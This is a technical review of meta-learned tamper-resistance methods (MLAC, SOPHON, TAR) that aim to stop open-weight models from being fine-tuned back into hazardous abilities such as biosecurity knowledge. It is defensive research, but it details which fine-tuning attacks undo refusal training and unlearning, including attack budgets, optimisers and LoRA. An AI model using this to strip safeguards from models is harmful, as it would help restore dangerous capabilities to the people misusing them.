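# Meta-learned tamper resistance and its overfitting to simulated attackers

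## Fine-tuning attacks and the idea of training against them

Developers of AI models often suppress some of a model's abilities, such as answering expert questions about biological weapons. If they also publish the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), anyone can try to restore those abilities by training the model further. A model is tamper-resistant to the extent that such attempts fail. Meta-learned tamper resistance is one way to pursue this. While building the safeguard, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. Real attempts may differ from the simulated ones, so the safeguard may overfit, meaning that it stops the simulated attempts but fails against others.

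There are three main methods. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) and used it to stop a small text model from learning to infer gender from professional biographies while it could still infer the profession. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image classifiers and diffusion models, aiming to make retraining on a forbidden subject take as much effort as training a new model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an eight-billion-parameter language model, in a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

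### What publishing the weights changes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, monitor use and close accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that none of these controls applies once the weights are open. Users can also remove safeguards that ship as separate code. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which users could remove by deleting a few lines. The only remaining protection is in the weights themselves, and the recipient can change those too. The developer cannot recall a release. Leaks have the same effect. In 2023, Meta's Llama model, which was meant only for approved applicants, appeared on public file-sharing services.

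The defender acts once, before release. The attacker then has a full copy of the weights, may know which defence the developer used, and can try as often as money allows. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computing power used in the original training, since anyone with that budget could train a model with no safeguard at all. They give 500 training steps as an example of a reasonable limit. A safeguard is therefore tamper-resistant only up to a given attack budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe, which is informative because it specifies both the tools and the time. A "TL-15" certificate, for example, means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

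The attacker also needs a model that still works after the attack. In *TamperBench*, a test suite for tamper resistance, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the most harmful result that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. At least one attack was highly effective within that limit against each of the 21 models they examined.

### Why refusal training and unlearning give way

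A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released model, meant to restore knowledge or behaviour that its developer suppressed. Short attacks are enough to undo the two most common safeguards.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them, and a little fine-tuning on examples of compliance brings it out. Tamirisa and colleagues measured how often a fixed set of adversarial prompts drew harmful answers. For an ordinary refusal-trained Llama model, the rate rose from 14.7% to 72.5%, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks. With Representation Rerouting, a stronger refusal method, it rose from 1.4% to 84.8%. Of the five safeguards compared, Representation Rerouting had the lowest rate before fine-tuning and the highest after, so resistance to adversarial prompts doesn't predict resistance to fine-tuning.

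Unlearning goes further and tries to remove the knowledge. The developer trains the model on a forget set, text whose content it should no longer know, and a retain set, text on which it should stay competent. To test the result, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. It has 4,157 questions in the preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and 3,668 in the conference version. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about that level. Without a safeguard, the Llama model that Tamirisa and colleagues used scored 70.5% on biosecurity, 47.8% on chemical security and 46.4% on cybersecurity. A safeguard can therefore lower the score by about 45 points on biosecurity before it reaches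 chance, but by little more than 20 on the other two subjects, so biosecurity results are the easiest to interpret.

On that scale, unlearning appears to work until someone fine-tunes the model. RMU, the method in the published WMDP paper, cut the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but after fine-tuning attacks the score averaged 64.9%, most of the way back to its original level. An earlier version of the method had seemed resistant to prompt-based attacks. In a small test by Li and colleagues, an automated prompt search broke the original model in under 50 steps but had not broken the unlearned model after 2,500.

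The likely reason is that both safeguards are trained to control the model's behaviour only at its released weights, not at the weights a few fine-tuning steps away. Henderson and colleagues write that earlier methods for removing content optimise the original model, while theirs optimises for poor performance after somebody has adapted it.

A low WMDP score is an indirect sign of safety. The questions deliberately avoid the most dangerous knowledge and instead cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge. There is some evidence that this substitution works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. They also note that a high score need not mean a model is dangerous, because it may know the facts but lack the reasoning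 to combine them.

A low score is less reliable evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The standard scoring program uses only which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable. Qi and colleagues observe that a model can fail to produce the letter and still supply the content in free text. A score of 25%, which is chance level, can therefore result from losing either the knowledge or the ability to answer in this format.

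### The parts of a fine-tuning attack

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each one, a program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and moves the weights a little way downhill. Whoever runs it has to settle several things:

- the data, which may or may not concern the suppressed subject, and the order in which the examples come;
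- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights;
- the learning rate, which scales each change, and its schedule over the run, for example a warm-up that raises the rate gradually over the first steps;
- the batch size and the number of steps;
- whether to train all the weights or to use LoRA, which trains small added matrices in their place.

Deng and colleagues add the starting point, since an attacker can keep the whole released model or reset its last layers first.

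Data order is the easiest of these to overlook. Most training programs shuffle the examples at random, and two runs that differ only in the shuffle end at different weights, so an attacker who repeats the same recipe is in effect making a new attempt.

Attackers can combine fine-tuning settings in too many ways for a developer to train against them all. The test attacks on TAR's biosecurity safeguard drew on four kinds of data, four optimisers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two choices of which weights to train. These values give 864 possible combinations (some of them redundant), before any variation in data order or number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks, which was a large evaluation by the standards of the field.

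### Simulating the attacker during training

The idea of training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks comes from adversarial training, a technique first developed to defend against adversarial inputs. The developer generates inputs that fool the model, trains the model to handle them, and repeats the process on the improved model. This is harder to do for attacks that change the weights, because each attack is itself a training run. The developer needs a way to choose starting weights based on how the model behaves after further training.

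All three defences adapt model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a technique for finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks in a few steps. MAML uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on a task, and the outer loop updates the starting weights based on how well the trained copy performs, so that the next copy will do better. The defences use the same loops to find starting weights from which the harmful task is instead hard to learn.

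In symbols, let $\theta$ be the weights that the developer will release. An attack $a$ starts from them and takes $K$ steps of its own:

$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k), \qquad a(\theta) = \theta_K .$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss that the attacker lowers, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the horizon. (Other optimisers replace the plain gradient step with their own rule.) This is the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to solve

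$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\,H(a(\theta))\,\big] + \lambda R(\theta),$$

where $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training attackers (the attacks that the defender simulates), $H$ measures how harmful the attacked model is, $R$ is the loss on material that the model should still handle well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term is indispensable. Without it the defender could overwrite the model with noise, which would resist every attack and be of no use to anyone. The three methods differ in their choice of $H$, in the attacks they sample and in how they compute the gradient of the first term, but they share this form.

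The formula minimises an average, and more computing power cannot fix this weakness. Henderson and colleagues describe the attacker as searching a set of procedures for the best one, while the defender samples from a stand-in for that set. The defender therefore minimises an average over the stand-in, even though the attacker will use the best procedure from the original set.

### The generalisation gap

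Both differences fit into one quantity. Let $H$ now be post-attack accuracy, the model's score on the suppressed subject after a fine-tuning attack, so that lower means a stronger safeguard. Let $A_{\text{test}}$ be the test attackers, the attacks that somebody runs afterwards to see whether the safeguard holds. The generalisation gap is the worst result over the test attackers minus the mean result over the training attackers:

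$$G = \max_{a \in A_{\text{test}}} H(a(\theta)) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A_{\text{train}}} H(a(\theta)).$$

Adding and subtracting the test mean splits it in two:

$$G = \underbrace{\big(\text{test mean} - \text{training mean}\big)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{test worst} - \text{test mean}\big)}_{\text{spread}} .$$

Suppose a safeguard holds its training attackers to a mean of 26%. Of ten test attackers, nine reach 28% and one reaches 68%, for a mean of 32%. The gap is 68 − 26 = 42 points, of which 6 are shift (32 − 26) and 36 are spread (68 − 32). A second safeguard has the same training mean, but all ten test attackers reach 52%, so its gap is 26 points, all of it shift. The first safeguard is much better on average (32% against 52%), but an attacker who can find the most successful method does better against it than against the second (68% against 52%).

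How much the spread matters depends on how hard that method is to find. Somebody picking at random would need about ten tries against the first safeguard, which is a modest obstacle, but only one try once the method became known. Partly for this reason, Hossain and colleagues report both a worst case and an average for each model, treating the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might have to do. An average also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. In the version of TAR's evaluation that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 test attackers applied the same basic approach to one dataset, and only two used LoRA, the most effective attack.

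A positive $G$ is not by itself evidence of overfitting. Even if the test attackers were exactly the training attackers, $G$ would be above zero unless all of them did equally well. The spread can never be negative, and if the mean stays fixed while evaluators find a stronger attack, the spread can only stay level or grow.

### What overfitting would mean

A tamper-resistant model has overfitted if the outer loop has adapted its weights to particular features of the simulated attacks, such as their optimiser, their length or the way they begin, and other attacks succeed because they lack those features. If this is happening, resistance should be much weaker against the test attackers than against the training attackers, and the gap should widen as the test attackers become less like the training ones.

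Attack strength is a confounder when testing for overfitting to simulated attackers. Test attackers usually run for more steps than training attackers, so they may succeed because they run longer rather than because they are unfamiliar. A fair comparison needs familiar and unfamiliar attacks of equal strength. An evaluator could check this by first running both on a model trained with ordinary unlearning and no simulated attackers.

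If unfamiliar attacks did no better than familiar ones against the meta-learned safeguard, that would be evidence against overfitting, however bad the worst-case result was. It would also be evidence against overfitting if the attacks used in training still succeeded against the finished model. The safeguard would then have failed to learn to stop even those attacks, so training against a wider range of attacks would be an odd remedy.

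## How MLAC and SOPHON simulate an attacker

MLAC and SOPHON both use the two nested loops but simulate the attacker differently. MLAC trains one attacker alongside the model, so that the attacker improves as the defence does. SOPHON simulates each attacker using fine-tuning settings drawn at random from a short list of common ones.

### MLAC: an attacker that learns

Henderson and colleagues judge a defence by comparing the released model with one whose weights are random. Anyone who wants a model for a harmful task can start from random weights, so the released model helps them only if it does better than that. For an attacker with a set $D_n$ of $n$ examples, the advantage is

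$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big),$$

where $\theta^{r}$ stands for random weights, $F$ for the fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can afford to try, and $M$ for the score on the harmful task. An ideal defence brings this to zero or below. Both terms are maxima because the attacker keeps the best attempt. Henderson and colleagues define a similar measure for computing cost, but they studied only the cost in data.

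The model has two parts. A feature extractor, with weights $\theta$, turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small prediction head turns those numbers into an answer. One head serves the permitted task. A second head, $w$, serves the harmful task and belongs to the simulated attacker, as does a learning rate $\alpha$. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The inner loop copies the extractor and the harmful head and trains both on the harmful task for $K$ steps, using the optimiser Adam at learning rate $\alpha$.
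2. After every step, the program measures the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful-task examples.
3. The outer loop changes the released weights to raise the average of these $K$ losses while lowering the loss on the permitted task.
4. It also changes the attacker's starting head and learning rate, this time to lower the average.

Writing $\bar{L}$ for the average harmful loss over the simulated attack, the two opposed updates are

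$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k, w_k), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_{\theta}\big[L_{\text{permitted}} - \bar{L}\,\big], \qquad (w, \alpha) \leftarrow (w, \alpha) - \eta_h \nabla_{(w,\alpha)} \bar{L},$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta_h$ are the outer loop's own learning rates. (In practice Adam replaces these plain gradient steps too.)

A learning rate affects the loss only through the steps that it scales, so the defender has to differentiate through the attack in order to learn it. Take an attack of a single plain gradient step, $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha g_0$. The chain rule gives

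$$\frac{dL(\theta_1)}{d\alpha} = -\,g_1 \cdot g_0,$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the gradients before and after the step. If they point in similar directions, the step was too short and the update raises $\alpha$. If they point in opposing directions, the step overshot and the update lowers it. The simulated attacker's learning rate therefore keeps moving towards whatever works best against the current model.

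Tuning the simulated attacker brings training closer to the worst case than random sampling would, because a defender who draws learning rates at random spends much of training on badly tuned attackers. However, MLAC tunes only the head and the learning rate, and Henderson and colleagues limited the simulated attacks to fine-tuning with close-to-optimal settings.

MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker to close a loophole in questions with two possible answers. A model that is always wrong on such questions has a very high loss, but anyone can get the right answers by reversing its outputs. Before measuring each loss, MLAC therefore fits a small linear correction to the copy's outputs, choosing the coefficients between −1 and 1 that make the true labels most probable. A reversed classifier then does as well as a correct one, so reversing the classifier no longer improves the outer loop's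 objective. In the experiments, this correction improved the defence only modestly.

### The biography experiment

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each subject's profession (the permitted task) and gender (the harmful one). On the original texts, a model with random weights learned to classify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretrained weights gave an attacker almost no advantage for a defence to remove. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", then ran 50,000 rounds of MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of the text model BERT.

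The test attacker used an automated search to run 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps (up to 1,000) and which intermediate layers were frozen. It could also compare settings on the whole evaluation set, which a real attacker with few examples couldn't do. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data samples.

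The protected model learned gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, regardless of the number of examples. (Henderson and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not tabulate them.) They also tested adversarial censoring, an earlier method that removes information from the model's current state, and found that it had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. Adversarial censoring is equivalent to MLAC with an inner loop of zero steps and no output correction, so this result suggests that MLAC's protection comes from simulating the attack. The length of the simulation mattered a great deal. An inner loop of 16 steps was enough to keep the attacker near the level of random weights, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

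This is limited evidence that a defence trained against a simulated attacker can generalise. The attacker kept the best of 50 attempts, so the result is close to the worst case over the search. The attacks were also much longer than the simulated ones, and some froze layers that the simulated attacker would have trained. But the search did not vary the optimiser, and the attacker's examples came from the same dataset as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues leave new datasets to future work, along with stronger adaptation methods such as adapter layers (small trainable layers added to a fixed model). They also foresee an attacker who resets part of the network to escape weights at which the harmful task is hard to learn, though that attacker would lose some of the benefit of the original training.

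The model remained good at classifying professions, and with few examples it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored the model, because MLAC had trained it on that task.

### SOPHON: attackers drawn from a list

In SOPHON, Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to image models. The largest classifier had 53.9 million parameters. Their goal is to maximize the loss after fine-tuning on a restricted subject while keeping the increase in loss on the original task below a set tolerance. This constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so SOPHON alternates between two phases.

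In the suppression phase, the program draws $N$ fine-tuning settings and trains a copy of the model with each for $K = 50$ steps on restricted images. After every step it tests the copy on other restricted images. The suppression loss is a weighted sum over all attacks and all steps,

$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\, \ell\big(\theta_k^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\theta_k^{(i)}$ are the weights after step $k$ of attack $i$, $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight and $\ell$ is the loss that measures how well the defence is working. The defender makes one update to the released weights based on this sum. In the preservation phase, the defender makes one ordinary training update on the original task. By default the two phases alternate 800 times.

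Every simulated attacker uses Adam and trains all the weights. It starts either from the whole released model or from the model with its last layer reset. The program draws the attacker's learning rate from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, and its batch size from five values between 50 and 250. With the two starting points, this makes 50 combinations.

To save computation, SOPHON uses the first-order approximation, applying the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the released weights. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the algorithm less accurate. The approximation also drops the terms MLAC uses to learn its attacker's learning rate, so SOPHON could not tune its attackers in the same way.

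### Why SOPHON replaced the usual losses

MLAC raises the attacker's cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. For a single image, this loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right class. Deng and colleagues found that raising it made their training unstable, because the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the right class has size $1 - p$. Ordinary training raises $p$, so the gradient shrinks and training settles, but a defender lowers $p$, so the gradient grows as the defence succeeds. The loss also has no upper limit at which training would stop.

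SOPHON instead minimizes a loss that is lowest when the model fails. One option is inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1 - p)$, whose gradient with respect to the same score has size $p$. As $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, this gradient shrinks with it, while the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy grows from 0.1 to 0.99.

The other option for classifiers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving each of $C$ classes the same probability. Its gradient for class $i$ is $p_i - 1/C$, which is zero when all the probabilities are equal. This loss needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification of the images it is applied to. Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled images and suppresses only the labelled task, so a developer could use it to block the inference of race from faces without blocking other uses of face images.

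For generators, Deng and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise in a corrupted image so that a program can remove it. The usual loss is the squared difference between predicted and true noise, and its gradient also grows with the error. SOPHON's "denial of service" loss is the squared size of the prediction, $\lVert f(x_t, t) \rVert^2$, where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds of added noise. This loss is smallest when the model predicts no noise, and so removes none. The true noise has a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of about 1. Before any attack, the protected model's error on restricted images was 0.990.

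Deng and colleagues show five classifier runs that failed with ordinary cross-entropy and three generator runs that failed with squared error, some ending in undefined numbers. They report using the two new classifier losses more than 200 times without instability.

### What each method simulated and what it tested

The table sets the training attackers beside the test attackers.

| Choice | MLAC, training | MLAC, test | SOPHON, training | SOPHON, test |
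|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One part of the biographies | Samples from another part | Half of the restricted dataset | The other half |
| Starting point | Released extractor, learned head | Released extractor, linear head | Whole model, or last layer reset | The same two |
| Weights trained | All | All, or some layers frozen | All | All, or last layer only |
| Optimiser | Adam | Not part of the search | Adam | Momentum, Nesterov, Adagrad, Adadelta, Adam |
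| Learning rate | One learned value | Searched | Five values, $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ | Five values, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| Steps | Up to 16 | Up to 1,000 | 50 | 4,000 to 20,000 |

Neither method was tested against an attacker who used a different dataset on the same subject. But SOPHON's tests varied the optimiser, so they provide more evidence than MLAC's about unfamiliar attackers.

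In the main test, Deng and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used SOPHON to try to keep it from learning CIFAR-10, another ten-class set on which guessing scores 10%. SOPHON lowered the model's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the protected model on CIFAR-10 with three methods, each for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 steps. Two of the methods trained all the weights, with or without first resetting the last layer, and SOPHON had simulated both. They reached 15.2% and 13.3% accuracy, compared with about 85% on the unprotected model and 62.7% for training from scratch. The third method, which SOPHON had not simulated, reset the last layer and trained only that layer. It reached 10.4%, but this is little evidence that SOPHON's protection generalises, because the method reached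 only 44.5% even on the unprotected model.

These tests used Momentum by default, but SOPHON had simulated only Adam, so the low figures come from an optimiser it had not simulated. The diffusion model also resisted fine-tuning on face images, the domain SOPHON was meant to block. Its error was 0.705 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, while training from scratch reached 0.490 in ten.

### The familiar optimiser recovers the task

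Deng and colleagues tested five optimisers, four of which were not used in training. They extended the runs to 50 epochs only for the three optimisers whose accuracy was rising. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Optimiser | Simulated in training? | Unprotected, 20 epochs | Protected, 10 epochs | Protected, 20 epochs | Protected, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | No | 85.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 | – |
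| Nesterov | No | 84.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | No | 84.6 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | No | 87.3 | 17.6 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | Yes | 89.9 | 10.0 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Adam reached 50.2% after 20 epochs, while the four unfamiliar optimisers averaged 24.9%. If SOPHON had overfitted to Adam, Adam should have done worse than the others. The three optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight during training (Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta) all made progress, while Momentum and Nesterov, which do not, made no real progress in the time allowed.

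The adaptive optimisers were also faster on the unprotected model, reaching 80% or more after one epoch, while Momentum and Nesterov reached about 50%. Attack strength may therefore explain much of the pattern.

Overfitting to the length of the simulated attacks is harder to rule out. Adam was still at 10.0% after ten epochs, which is 2,500 steps or 50 times the simulated horizon, and succeeded only later. The successful attack therefore used an optimiser from the simulation but ran for much longer than the simulated attacks. A longer attack is also stronger, and this experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar length from that of greater strength.

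Deng and colleagues conclude that the resistance "generalizes well to other optimizers", because even the successful attacks took longer than training from scratch. By their estimate, the attacker needed about ten times as much effort and scored 10.1 to 13.4 points higher. The extra effort matters, but by their own definition an attacker who does better than training from scratch has partly succeeded. The Adagrad results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs. Some runs must have recovered most of the task performance while others barely improved, and an attacker needs only one good run.

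The learning-rate tests point to two other weaknesses. At a rate of $10^{-2}$, which SOPHON had simulated, the protected model averaged 39.2% accuracy and the unprotected one 41.9%, both with very large variation between runs. Deng and colleagues regard this rate as too high for fine-tuning either model, but the protection made almost no difference there. At the lowest rates, the protected model's accuracy fell to about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model can avoid the right answer that reliably only if it still has information about which answer is right. This is the ten-class version of the loophole that MLAC's output correction was meant to close, and SOPHON's algorithm has no equivalent step.

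Deng and colleagues also tried LoRA in preliminary experiments. They say SOPHON remained effective, but they give no figures and describe its effectiveness against such techniques as unknown.

### The adaptations to language models

All of these results come from the methods' own developers. Tamirisa and colleagues provide an outside test, but they had to modify both methods substantially for language models. They call the adapted versions MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning that the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Poor results could come from the adaptation rather than the original method, and Tamirisa and colleagues also developed TAR, the method they were comparing with these two. This evidence does not show how the original models would fare against attackers chosen by somebody else.

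The table below shows the results for biosecurity, in per cent. Retain accuracy is the score on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted field, and the last column is an average over the fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
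| SOPHON-AR | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

For MLAC-AR, Tamirisa and colleagues kept the central idea of raising the attacker's cross-entropy. Training diverged under various settings, much as Deng and colleagues' analysis would predict. Tamirisa and colleagues then capped the loss at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability (about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens). With the cap, training produced a safeguard that partly worked. The attacks restored about half of the accuracy the safeguard had removed, and the model had lost 18 points on general knowledge before the attacks. MLAC-AR did better in chemical security and cybersecurity, where accuracy after attack was 33.6% and 35.1%, but its retain accuracy in cybersecurity fell to 36.0%.

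The 50.6% shows that the safeguard failed under attack, though it had held beforehand. This is overfitting only if the safeguard had stopped its training attackers, and there is some evidence that this kind of loss does not achieve that. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR with a capped cross-entropy loss of this type, the defence raised the attacker's loss only at the start of the simulated attack, and the attacker quickly recovered within the same simulation. Averaging over steps permits this, because a very high loss at the first few steps can offset a low loss at the rest. If MLAC-AR failed in the same way, it had not learned to stop even the attacks it was trained against. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report its results against its training attackers separately, so these figures are not enough to calculate its generalisation gap.

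SOPHON-AR has the lowest post-attack biosecurity accuracy in the comparison, 28.3% against TAR's 35.2%, but its retain accuracy was only 27.2% before any attack. That is 2.2 points above chance, compared with 42.3 for the unprotected model, so training had destroyed about 95% of the measurable general knowledge along with the biosecurity knowledge. The same happened in the other two subjects, where retain accuracy was slightly below chance. Tamirisa and colleagues used SOPHON's alternating phases and inverse cross-entropy, and they report that despite heavy tuning the training did not converge well enough to give a usable model.

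The test attacks also left the model near chance, so the result is not evidence of overfitting. It is not evidence of tamper resistance either, since a model overwritten with noise would produce the same pattern. The method had already failed to balance suppressing one subject with preserving the rest. The original SOPHON achieved this balance on image classifiers, losing a few points of accuracy.

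## How TAR simulates an attacker

TAR keeps the two nested loops of MLAC and SOPHON but adds a stage before them. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which fine-tuning could easily undo, and then trains the model to keep that safeguard under simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues built separate versions for biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and refusal, all starting from Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the biosecurity version most thoroughly.

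### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

For hazardous knowledge, the initial safeguard is Random Mapping, which scrambles the way the model represents text on the suppressed subject. When a language model reads a text, each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Random Mapping gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed random vector and trains the hidden states for forget-set text to line up with these vectors. It minimises

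$$L_{\text{map}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\,1 - \big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, r(x)\big)\big|\,\Big] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}),$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the hidden states, $r(x)$ for the random vectors and $L_{\text{LM}}$ for the usual loss for predicting the next token. The cosine is 1 or −1 when two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular.

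Each random vector depends only on the token, not on the words around it. If the alignment were perfect, a token would have the same representation in every biosecurity text, apart from the vector's length and sign, so later layers couldn't use its context. In other texts the same token must keep a useful representation, because the second term penalises poor predictions on the retain set. The model therefore has to learn to tell the suppressed subject from everything else.

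### One round of tamper-resistance training

The second stage repeats the following round 750 times for each of the three knowledge safeguards:

1. The program picks a training attacker and a batch of held-out text from the forget set.
2. The inner loop copies the model and trains the copy on the attacker's data for $K = 64$ steps.
3. At several points along the attack, the program measures a tamper-resistance loss on the held-out batch and computes its gradient.
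4. It then goes back to the unattacked weights and computes the gradient of a retain loss on ordinary text.
5. The outer loop updates the unattacked weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Each round works towards the objective that all three methods share, here with the tamper-resistance loss as the measure of harm and a separate weight on each term:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

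If $\theta_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps of the simulated attack and $S$ is the set of steps at which the program measures the loss, one round computes

$$g_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big).$$

In practice, a variant of the Adam optimiser replaces the plain gradient step. Like SOPHON, TAR uses the first-order approximation to avoid differentiating through the 64 steps.

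The attacker trains on 80% of the forget text, and the program measures the tamper-resistance loss on the other 20%, so a copy that has only memorised its training passages doesn't count as a successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues split the data because earlier work on first-order meta-learning had found worse performance without proper held-out batches.

The retain loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\,L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2\,\Big].$$

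The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second keeps its hidden states on that text close to those of a fixed reference model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that matching hidden states helps preserve general ability. Their equation uses the model after Random Mapping as the reference, but their pseudocode uses the original model.

The retain loss can protect the right abilities only if the retain set contains no forget-set material. In the first release, a set of instruction-following examples contained a significant amount of it, so training preserved some of the content it was supposed to suppress. Prompts could then draw that content out without any fine-tuning. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) replaced the biosecurity model in their code repository, *tamper-resistance*, with a retrained one. The results below come from their revised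 paper, which uses retrained models.

### The losses for knowledge and for refusal

The simulated attacker lowers cross-entropy, but the defender doesn't simply raise it, as MLAC does. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. As a loss to be minimised, this is

$$L_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

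where $T$ is the number of positions in the text, $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the attacked model gives to token $v$ at position $t$.

This loss is lowest when every token is equally probable. The attacker's cross-entropy is then the same for any text, so the attacker has learned nothing useful about the held-out passages. Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because MLAC's capped loss had hindered the simulated attacker only in its first steps.

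Entropy would be a poor target for a refusal safeguard, since the model should still answer a harmful request with a coherent refusal. TAR instead uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here each pair has a refusal, $y^{+}$, and a harmful answer, $y^{-}$, to the same request $x$. The loss at step $k$ of the attack is

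$$L_{\text{TR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $p_{\text{base}}$ gives the probabilities from the original model. The loss is low when the attacked model favours the refusal more strongly than the original model did. The attacker, meanwhile, trains the copy to produce harmful answers.

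### Many attacks from one run

The objective averages over many simulated attacks, including attacks of different lengths. Running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 64 = 2{,}080$ training steps for a single update of the released weights. TAR instead runs one 64-step attack and treats the weights at intermediate points as the results of shorter attacks. To save more time, the program can measure the tamper-resistance loss at only some of these points. For example, measuring it after every fourth step gives the results of 16 attacks from one run.

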